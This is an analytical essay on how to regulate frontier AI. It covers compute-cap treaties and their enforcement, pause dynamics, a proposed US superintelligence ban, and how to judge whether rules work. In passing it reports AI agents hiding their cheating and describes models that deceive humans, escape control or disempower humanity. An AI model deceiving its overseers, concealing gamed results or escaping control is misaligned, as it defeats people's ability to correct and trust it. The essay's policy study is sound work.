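*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full text of a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Nobody could use more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP) to train a new model, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> to train an existing one further. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The inspectors could examine the code and data, and would allow only techniques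 on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Unlike Hibbard's 2003 draft, the text specifies how to count an operation.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the proposed limit to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025, 50 to 100 models already exceeded it. People could keep using these models, partly because many had published weights that no government could recall.

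To enforce the limits, the coalition would first have to find the chips. Each country would have 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>, so an unmonitored cluster of the permitted size could exceed the ceiling only very slowly.

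Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. Running a finished model (inference) would remain legal. With the methods of 2025, training requires much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables would allow inference but prevent training. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun work to check that it matched what the owners had declared. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify. Secure monitoring devices inside the chips might eventually replace some of the inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect the devices to take two to five years to develop.

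The draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, allows training across scattered sites, or improves AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. The leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, which might be few enough for inspectors to interview them and track where they work.

A country that suspected another of cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, and inspectors would get access to the site within 24 hours of approval. Countries could respond to a violation with sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort a military attack on the data centre. The other members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression.

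These last provisions look like the weakest in the draft. The council that approves challenge inspections would initially consist of the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Each would then have to rely on its spies and on whistleblowers, whom the draft protects and offers asylum. A nuclear power also seems unlikely to accept the bombing of its data centres because it had promised to.

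Scher and colleagues believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. They name several things that could defeat it, including more efficient training methods, a new kind of AI that needs few chips, countries that don't take part, and secret state projects. They also acknowledge the political will doesn't exist. The conference version (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, July 2026) repeats both judgements.

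The claim that the technical means of enforcement are sufficient has become harder to defend. The 2025 text assumes that existing models can't do much to advance AI research, so people can safely keep running them. But METR's November assessment suggests that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. If existing models can improve training methods, inspectors will have to examine inference too, which is much harder. *The Closing Window*, by one of the draft's authors, points out that a model needing 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Its developer also can't prove to a rival country that it has deleted every copy.

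### Two other designs

Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed the same ceiling two years before MIRI but left most of the enforcement to later negotiations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 paper on how to build a "pause button" for AI, focuses on enforcement and doesn't specify a numerical cap.

| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti and Wasil | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* |
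|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or 10<sup>23</sup> for further training of existing models | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | None fixed, though it mentions 10<sup>25</sup> as an example |
| Duties below the ceiling | Approval and monitoring from 10<sup>22</sup> | Safeguards, such as audits and risk assessments, from 10<sup>21</sup> | Not specified |
| Models already above the ceiling | People may keep using them | Governments must prohibit possession and use | Not specified |
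| Main means of enforcement | Inspectors in declared data centres | Countries report their own chips, and negotiate an inspection agency | Limits built into chips, a chip registry, and controls on production and export |
| Who revises the ceiling | A technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | A conference at least once a year, and later the agency | An expert panel, guided by tests of what models can do |

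The possession ban in Miotti and Wasil's treaty would be very hard to enforce now, since anyone may have downloaded a model that exceeds the ceiling. A rule of this kind can quickly fall behind the technology.

The hardware described in the pause-button paper could make enforcement less intrusive. A chip that stopped at a set number of operations, or didn't work without a licence, wouldn't need an on-site inspector. But the paper acknowledges that some of these devices aren't ready, and they wouldn't restrict the ordinary chips that people already own.

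### How fast a ceiling loses its force

Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every T months. After t months, a developer could obey a fixed legal cap and still build a model that would originally have required 2<sup>t/T</sup> times the cap. If T is 8, that factor reaches 2<sup>36/8</sup>, or about 23, after three years.

By the same formula, the ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> that MIRI proposed in 2025 would permit about eight times as much as Miotti and Wasil's identical ceiling would have in 2023. Miotti and Wasil had expected this, and wanted governments to lower the limit over time.

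Estimates of T vary widely. MIRI's draft assumes that the computation needed falls to a third each year, which makes T about 7.6 months. *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year, and the 60-fold rate makes T about two months. The table shows what different rates would mean for the ceiling and for an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s. The first row shows a hypothetical case in which a ban on research makes progress half as fast as in the second.

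| Halving time (T) | What the cap is worth after 1 year | After 3 years | Time the cluster would need after 3 years for a model that first took it 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7 times as much | 5 times | 5 months |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 23 times | 1 month |
| 7.6 months (threefold a year) | 3 times | 27 times | 4 weeks |
| 2 months (60-fold a year) | 60 times | 216,000 times | 5 minutes |

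Progress is very unlikely to continue at the rate in the last row for three years, but even one year at that rate would cut the cluster's time from two years to 12 days.

Regulators could lower the ceiling as methods improved, but they would also have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters. If methods improved threefold a year, that limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two, and less than one after three. By then the rules would apply to equipment that individuals own. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

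This is their main reason for restricting research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) supports them on one point. It concluded that caps on computation alone were unlikely to dramatically slow improvements in training methods, after calculating what share of known improvements had needed less computation than various caps would allow.

A research ban wouldn't have to work perfectly to help, as the first row of the table shows. But progress can come in jumps. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' ordinary progress. A single discovery of that size could make a safe limit unsafe before anyone revised it. The head of MIRI's proposed technical body could lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the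 change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it.

### How long a pause could last

Even if the ceiling held, a paused country would have to worry about how quickly a rival could overtake it by cheating. In the main example in *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), a follower six months behind the leader could catch up in 12 months if the leader stopped. Catching up takes longer than the original lead because most of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, which gets harder as the gap closes.

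Computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a follower that began to cheat after one year would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that began after two years would need 5.7 months. The leader would have that long to detect the cheating and respond.

The payoffs determine how much monitoring the countries need. Each gets 2.5 if both obey, 3.2 if it cheats and nobody responds in time, and 1 if both race. If p is the chance of detection in time, the expected payoff from cheating is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2. This falls to 2.5 when p is about 32%, so a system that would miss two cheats out of three can still deter a country. If a country cheated anyway, such a system would probably not detect it in time.

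As the time to respond shrinks, the countries must spend more on monitoring to keep p at 32%. Neither country will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. At the monitoring cost assumed in the example, spending reaches this limit when the response time falls to 6.9 months, nearly 19 months into the pause. Cooperation could last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but could not start if it cost twice as much. If both countries also did the same amount of safety research, and could verify it, the pause could last about 25 months. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, too quickly for an agreement at the assumed cost.

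The durations are illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs and costs. They also depend on the assumption that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself. In the model, the leader would still reach the most advanced stage first after a three-year pause, even if the follower had cheated from the start.

But the mechanism is plausible, and it is a problem for plans that require a long halt. The AI Futures Project proposes a pause from 2035 to 2040, and MIRI thinks decades might be necessary. MIRI's draft would partly address the problem by letting its council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. In Gan's model, the response time shrinks only because computing power grows, so freezing the supply would stop it from shrinking. However, better training methods could still help cheaters, and the limit would leave people with fewer chips for running existing AI.

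### Banning superintelligence by name

A law can also ban the dangerous technology itself without limiting the amount of computation. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary released by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office on 3 September 2026, described a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

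The bill's first definition of superintelligence included AI that only matched people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which is close to the usual definition of AGI. On the same day, OpenAI released Astra, a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If it did, the bill would have banned a product already on sale.

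The wording had changed by the time Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the bill now covered AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", or that is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. This is a clear improvement, because matching human performance is no longer enough for an AI to be covered. But somebody still has to decide how to count domains, and nobody can safely test whether a system could destroy humanity.

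To catch dangerous systems earlier, the bill also prohibits "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of them, including the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify its own functions. These are more useful warning signs, but a strict reading of "deceive humans" would cover many existing models. For example, OpenAI's agents hid their cheating in July. A regulator would need to specify how much deception, and under what conditions, makes a model illegal.

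The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. It would probably be too late by then, since the definition of superintelligence includes systems that could overthrow the government. The requirement that developers submit plans before starting work is more useful, because the agency could act before a superintelligence existed.

A ban on superintelligence would be very effective if people obeyed it, but inspectors can't check compliance in advance. Inspectors can check a compute ceiling, but it prevents superintelligence only if building one takes more computation than the ceiling allows. MIRI's draft combines the two. It defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build it, so an inspector has to prove only that the training run was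 too large. The rule would therefore treat a company with an oversized but harmless model as though it were building a superintelligence.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, in support of the ban. Roll Call reported that the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach". President Trump told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", though he was using the term as a new name for AI in general.

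Several company leaders have said they would stop or slow down if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites such statements by Hassabis in January 2026 and Amodei in February. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would not meet their condition by itself, because it would make the American pause compulsory immediately but only direct the government to pursue agreements with other countries.

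### What happens when the pause ends

Critics of pauses worry that AI might advance so fast after a pause ends that nobody has time to notice a problem and correct it. Chip factories and researchers would keep working during the pause, so developers could then use several years' worth of new hardware and ideas at once.

The backlog could be large. If computing power doubles every six months, there will be 64 times as much after a three-year halt. If the computation needed for a given ability also halves every eight months, each unit will do 23 times as much. Together, these gains would let developers restart with the equivalent of about 1,400 times the computing power they had when they stopped.

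*Agreements Have a Clock* suggests that this might speed up research. In Gan's models, progress that takes 18 months at full speed takes less than four months after a three-year pause. The speedup is smaller than the increase in hardware, because four times the computing power only doubles the pace.

In the model, a pause nevertheless reduces the chance of catastrophe, from 80% if both countries race to 2.3% if they pause for three years and continue their safety research. That result depends on two generous assumptions. First, the model measures danger by the steps in ability and the time spent at each level, so taking the same steps faster adds no risk, although critics fear that it would. Second, the danger ends when the first country finishes, perhaps because it can then protect everyone. Under this second assumption, a two-year pause reduces the risk to 7%, but if the other country carries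 on to the end, the pause reduces it only to 79%.

Governments could reduce the backlog by raising the ceiling in small steps, with tests between them, so that developers couldn't use all the new chips at once. They could also limit the hardware. A bill that Sanders introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. It would reduce the backlog in the United States, but not abroad.

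MIRI's research ban would limit the backlog of ideas that builds up during a pause, but it would work less well the longer the pause lasted, because people can think without publishing. A short pause would create a smaller backlog but might not give safety researchers enough time. The case for a pause is therefore much stronger if safety researchers have a definite plan for using it and governments decide in advance how to restart.

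### Secrecy, surveillance and lost benefits

A secret project is the most obvious threat to a halt. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. At the speeds they assume, 1,000 H100s could perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 12 days. Those chips would cost around $31 million, which is cheap for a government and for many companies.

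So a determined cheat could probably exceed the limit. But the limit is deliberately low, and a hidden cluster of that size would at first produce only a model roughly like those of 2025. A superintelligence would presumably need far more computation, so the cheat would have to hide more chips and people for longer. This margin shrinks as methods improve, which makes the research ban important here too.

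That ban also raises the most troubling civil liberties concerns in the plan. Inspectors would interview scientists, follow their careers and be stationed in some of their workplaces, and governments would punish people for pursuing certain ideas. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could misuse these powers. They suggest reducing the danger by defining the powers narrowly, using them openly and having several countries control them. But the powers might not stay narrow, because the draft lets its technical body widen the definition of restricted research as AI changes.

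They also argue that the alternative would concentrate power more. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology ever made. The agreement would prevent that, but it would give the American and Chinese governments a veto over advanced AI everywhere. Other members could suggest amendments, which the two governments could ignore. A broader council would be fairer, though it might take longer to agree on an emergency change.

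Finally, a halt would deprive people of whatever benefits more capable AI would have brought, including new medicines. The draft reduces this loss by letting people use existing models and by allowing exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. But existing models would go out of date, and companies couldn't train them much further.

Scher and colleagues answer that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. That is a powerful reason to act, but the benefit of a halt is only the part of the risk that it removes. If secret projects or a badly managed restart left a 6% chance of extinction, the halt would have removed four percentage points. That could still justify enormous sacrifices, since each point is an expected loss of about 80 million lives in a world of eight billion people. If the halt merely postponed the same 10% risk, it would give people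 extra years of safety but would not make the eventual AI any safer.

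## Why is there still no agreement on which approach works best?

Nobody can tell from experience whether a halt, audits, licences or liability would remove the risk of extinction or only postpone it, because the catastrophe they are meant to prevent has never happened.

### A clean record is weak evidence

If something hasn't happened in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its chance per trial is about 3/n. If ten frontier developers work for five years without a catastrophe, that gives 50 developer-years as trials, so the risk could still be as high as 6% per developer per year. With ten developers, that would mean a 46% chance of a catastrophe somewhere each year.

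If the true risk is 1% per developer-year and a new law halves it, the chance of 50 safe developer-years is about 61% without the law and 78% with it. Someone who initially gave the law a 50% chance of working should raise that only to 56% after seeing 50 safe developer-years. Ruling out a risk of 1% would take 300 safe developer-years, or 30 years with ten developers.

Even this is too optimistic, because it treats the risk as constant. Five safe years with weaker models are poor evidence that a much stronger one is safe. And nobody would be left to record an extinction, so anyone who checks the record will find no such failure in it.

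Aviation regulators have much better evidence for estimating risk than AI regulators would. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) notes that American rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour. Engineers can support such a figure by testing parts and studying millions of past flights. The group's example of a limit for AI is a 1% existential risk per company per month, which outside assessors would have to estimate largely by judgement.

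A regulator could track something easier to observe than risk, but each substitute can mislead. A compliance score measures whether developers obey a rule, not whether the rule works. Reported incidents can rise while actual incidents fall. If a law cut actual incidents from 200 a year to 100 but raised the share that companies detect and report from 10% to 60%, the official count would rise from 20 to 60.

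The count also depends on what qualifies as an incident. The United States still has no settled definition of a reportable incident under a cybersecurity law that Congress passed in 2022 (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds similar uncertainty in Europe, where the whole reporting duty depends on the definition of a "serious incident".

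It is also hard to tell from financial losses whether a rule works. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even if a rule prevented all of the $68 billion in losses they expect from public access to a model like Mythos Preview, the effect would be hard to detect because the total is so uncertain.

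One proposal for AI that automates AI research is to measure speed instead of harm. An auditor would establish the normal rate of progress and check whether a new model breaks the trend. But rapid progress isn't the same as danger, and people can disagree about the speed too. In August 2026, benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, while Anthropic's own tests did show one. METR's November assessment also found an acceleration at Anthropic.

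### Different dangers need different rules

Even with better measurements, people would still want different policies because they fear different things. Some fear that outsiders might misuse a model, for example to design a virus before anyone has a defence against it. Others fear that a developer might lose control of a model inside its own laboratory, or that rival states might take risks to avoid losing a race. Still others fear that a company's internal models might get so far ahead of the public ones that the few people who control them could seize power.

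| Danger | Disclosure and audits | Licensing | Liability | Limit on computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by outsiders | Some help: officials learn which safeguards fail | Strong for models the developer still hosts, weak once it has published the weights | Useful for modest harms, if victims can trace the model | Weak: criminals can use existing models |
| Loss of control inside a laboratory | Useful if the duty covers internal models and somebody can act on the report | Strong if it covers training, weak if it covers only release | Weak: the company couldn't pay for the worst outcome | Strong while dangerous models need large training runs |
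| A race between states | Mixed: openness can build trust or reveal that a rival is close | Weak alone: it doesn't bind foreign developers | Very weak: states can protect their own projects from lawsuits | Strong if both sides accept inspection, risky if one stops alone |
| Seizure of power by a few | Useful: the public learns what insiders have | May make it worse by leaving fewer developers | Weak: people who seize power can ignore the courts | Mixed: it restrains companies but gives governments control of the chips |

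Strict licensing is the clearest case where reducing one risk seems to conflict with reducing another. Someone who fears an escaped AGI may want only two or three developers, under constant supervision. But to someone who fears a seizure of power, concentrating AGI development in so few hands seems to make that seizure much easier.

Winter and Bullock see the same problem in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. They think the government abused powers intended for wartime emergencies and foreign adversaries to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. But in a real emergency, officials might need those powers, such as the power to force a developer to change a model. Winter and Bullock therefore left wider emergency powers out of their proposals. They suggest that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, which would protect people from officials without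 weakening safety rules for companies.

Combining instruments can cover more of the dangers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes national rules based on computing power, an international agency to certify them, and an agreement not to export advanced chips to countries without certification. This gives countries that import chips a good reason to regulate. China has less reason to do so because it is building its own chip supply chain, as Marsh observes in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*.

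### Beliefs about AI and about government

Which kind of regulation people favor also depends on how fast they expect AI to advance. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project predicts that AI will begin recursive self-improvement within 2 to 10 years. Someone who believes this, and thinks alignment is hard, will put little trust in liability, because a lawsuit over the first serious accident might still be in court when self-improvement began. Rules on releasing models would also miss the main danger, which would arise inside a laboratory. This person will want to limit or stop research on more capable AI before self-improvement begins.

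Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that people can keep control of AI without "drastic policy interventions". If they are right, harm will mostly arrive gradually and in particular industries, so courts and existing agencies can learn from each accident. Liability would then look much better than a halt or a strict licence. A halt would give up years of benefits to prevent something that was never likely, and a strict licence would protect a few companies from competition.

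Opinions about government also matter because the same law could lower or raise the risk, depending on how well officials run it. For example, a hypothetical licence might halve the risk of catastrophe if run well, but raise it by a quarter if run badly, perhaps because officials approve reckless developers and obstruct careful ones. The table gives the expected risk with this licence in place.

| Risk without the licence | 60% chance that officials run it well | 20% chance that officials run it well |
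|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 22% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

With these numbers, the licence reduces the risk only if the chance of competent administration is above one third, however large the danger is. So two people who agree that AI is extremely dangerous can disagree about whether licensing would help. Even if they agree that it would, they can disagree about whether the improvement justifies licensing, since it is four percentage points in one case and a fifth of a point in the other.

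The AI Futures Project thinks the best rule would limit each company's estimated risk directly, because developers could then earn permission to continue by making their systems safer. But it admits that this rule is more vulnerable to malicious or incompetent officials, who could use a subjective risk estimate against a company they disliked. A fixed limit on the computing power used for research is cruder but easier to apply equally.

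People with similar forecasts can also disagree. Marsh, who has worked closely with the AI Futures Project, reports that its members disagree about whether export controls are good. A larger American lead might push China to negotiate, but it might also make the United States less interested in a deal.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Time would settle some of these disputes, but a technology becomes harder to control while people wait. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people could control it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become part of the economy and is hard to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that groups with an interest in the technology have by then formed around it, and they resist control.

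The conditions for regulating AGI have changed somewhat since Hibbard drafted his rule in 2003. He had no large industry to oppose him, but he had to guess what future AI would be like. Legislators in 2026 can learn from real incidents, but they also face a rich industry.

Collingridge's remedy was to rely less on prediction and make decisions that people can correct or reverse. That favours a temporary rule over a permanent one. It also counts against some choices that look like inaction, such as letting developers publish a model's weights, because nobody can take back published weights, let alone an AGI that has escaped.

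### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock apply similar reasoning in a strategy they call radical optionality. They assume that within ten years AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and that nobody knows what risks it will bring or how best to handle them. They also assume that AI's military uses will eventually require some government oversight, and that building the capacity for oversight takes years. They conclude that governments should build that capacity now and wait to impose strict rules until the need is clear.

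Developers would report confidentially to the government about their most advanced models, and employees could safely report a serious danger even if nobody had broken the law. Governments would test models themselves, help protect model weights from theft, and recruit far more experts, including a reserve corps for emergencies. Agencies, rather than legislatures, would define which models count as frontier models, because a threshold written into legislation can quickly become outdated. SB 1047 set its threshold at $100 million, but within months DeepSeek produced a leading model from a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

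Winter and Bullock's proposal is "radical" in its budget: they would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money on a measure if the other 5% improved the outcome of such a large change. They are much less willing to slow innovation, partly because new technologies have usually benefited people in the long run. That record is a reasonable starting point for most technologies, but a weak guide to one that might cause extinction, because nobody would have survived to record an earlier technology that did.

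One objection is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that testing and recruitment are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. Their answer is more convincing for a testing centre than for an agency that can change the scope of a law.

A more serious objection is that waiting is safe only if AI progress is slow enough for the government to get from a clear warning to a working rule before the danger arrives. Suppose legislation takes six months and finding the staff to enforce it takes another twelve. If the warning comes a year before the danger, the rule will be six months late. Recruiting the staff in advance could cut the total to nine months, which is soon enough. But if AI research speeds up and the warning comes only six months ahead, even nine months will be too long. Amodei's warning in September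 2026 gave Congress only 6 to 12 months.

Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may no longer be enough if transformative AI is imminent and severe dangers are appearing. But they don't specify what evidence should trigger stricter rules, and people with different views about AI will disagree about when preparation has stopped being enough.

A legislature could reduce the delay by passing a strict rule now that takes effect only when AI crosses a threshold. Winter and Bullock mention such "if-then" rules, and the Institute for Progress recommends them for slowing automated AI research. Once AI crossed the Institute's threshold, companies would have incentives to move computing power and staff from the riskiest research to serving customers or to safety work. Even with the law already passed, somebody must still choose the threshold and notice when a model crosses it.

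### Pacing when nobody knows what the time will buy

Slowing down helps only if people use the time well, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks what a regulator can guarantee without knowing this. The regulator wants to keep the risk of catastrophe across three companies below about 5% a month. It also wants no advance to arrive more than a year late, so that a foreign rival can't overtake the companies.

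In Gan's main scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months, so the regulator has 30 months in all. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the danger would have to halve 5.8 times. If safety research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's forecasts imply, each halving takes at least 2.9 months, even with all computing power devoted to it. The work would then take at least 17.2 months, which is within the 30 available. If research is less than 57% as productive as that (17.2 ÷ 30), the work would take more than 30 months, and no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

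At 69% or more, the regulator can keep both by requiring a year of safety research before development continues. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results don't settle the question. At 69%, customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI over five years, and they get nothing for the first 30 months. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least as high as the forecasts imply, a plan of this kind could reduce the loss to 4.1%. Research into how well safety research works could therefore make the loss from regulation much smaller.

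The ceiling still allows a high total risk, since a risk of nearly 5% a month compounds to 77% over 30 months. The year-long plan has a total risk of only 8% because its monthly risk stays well below the ceiling most of the time.

Gan also tests rules that slow development without setting a risk ceiling. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and published safety research. Another would bar companies from using their newest models for AI research. If safety research were useless, the delay would only prolong the danger. In that case, Gan's versions of these rules would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 and 16.8 percentage points, respectively.

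A regulator also has to choose whether to leave the development time or the risk uncertain. Fixed shares of computing power determine how long development takes, but the risk then depends on how productive safety research is. A risk ceiling limits the risk, so the development time depends on that productivity instead. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling delays development by a year if safety research is as productive as the forecasts imply, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. People who mainly fear China will therefore prefer fixed shares, while those who mainly fear losing control will prefer the ceiling.

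Moving computing power from customers to safety research, without slowing development, avoids some of this conflict. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that if customers gave up 11.5% of the services they would receive during the 18 months, the risk could fall from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it started lower. If the research turned out to be useless, customers would lose some services but the risk would not rise. A regulator could also commit to a fixed share in advance with little loss, unless safety research also made AI more capable. That exception matters because safety research and capability research are hard to separate. The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the results, so that a company presenting capability research as safety research would be helping its competitors.

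In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study how to regulate a company that may know more than the regulator about a technology's dangers and care less about harm to others. People can learn about those dangers by scaling the technology up, which may be irreversible, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. In each period, the regulator caps how far the company may scale the technology at the level the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself, and revises the cap as it learns more. The company may go slower, and in the model its caution never leaves the public worse off.

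The regulator also never has a reason to abandon this policy, so a company can't gain by waiting for it to give in. But the proof covers only a single company with no rivals, and the regulator must be able to see how far the company has gone. How well the limit is set also depends on the regulator's information, which is another reason to build expertise early.

### What most people could accept

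A few measures look worthwhile under most of these beliefs. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (*Asterisk*, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor joined three forecasters who expect AI to transform the world within a decade. Although their forecasts differ, all five favour transparency from developers, independent audits and governments that can track AI's progress. They also want to prevent AI from controlling critical systems by itself or improving itself unmonitored. Agreement between people with such different forecasts is better evidence that a measure is robust than support from one side alone.

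The Institute for Progress looked for measures that would be cheap or useful even if the risks of automated AI research are low. Its 23 recommendations include research into ways to verify how others use their chips, and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal centre that tests models. But it also recommends stronger export controls, which Marsh isn't sure would help.

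Marsh is confident about only two policies. One is a joint committee of Congress to investigate AGI. The other combines a registry of AI chips with equipment that would let data centres run existing models but not train new ones. A registry would help enforce export controls, a national compute limit or a treaty, so a government could start one before deciding among them.

Expertise is useful for the same reason. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed framework in which the federal centre must test models before release but can't block them, and developers may release a model if the centre misses its deadline. If the centre had too few staff, it would miss many deadlines, and developers could release those models before testing was finished. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also supports public institutions that can evaluate frontier AI.

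Libertarians such as Adam Thierer, whom Winter and Bullock discuss, want to rely on existing laws and voluntary standards, and may still object to a larger agency as the first step towards heavy regulation. Someone who fears a government seizure of power has a reason to oppose the chip registry in particular, because officials could use it to find out whose machines to take.

People who share MIRI's forecasts might accept all of these measures and still consider them a failure, because developers could obey them and build a superintelligence anyway. Winter and Bullock reply that supporters of stricter rules should back the modest ones too, since an international ban has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. Whether this is good advice depends on whether passing a modest law, such as one creating a testing centre, makes a stricter one easier to pass or leads politicians to decide that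 they have already dealt with AI.
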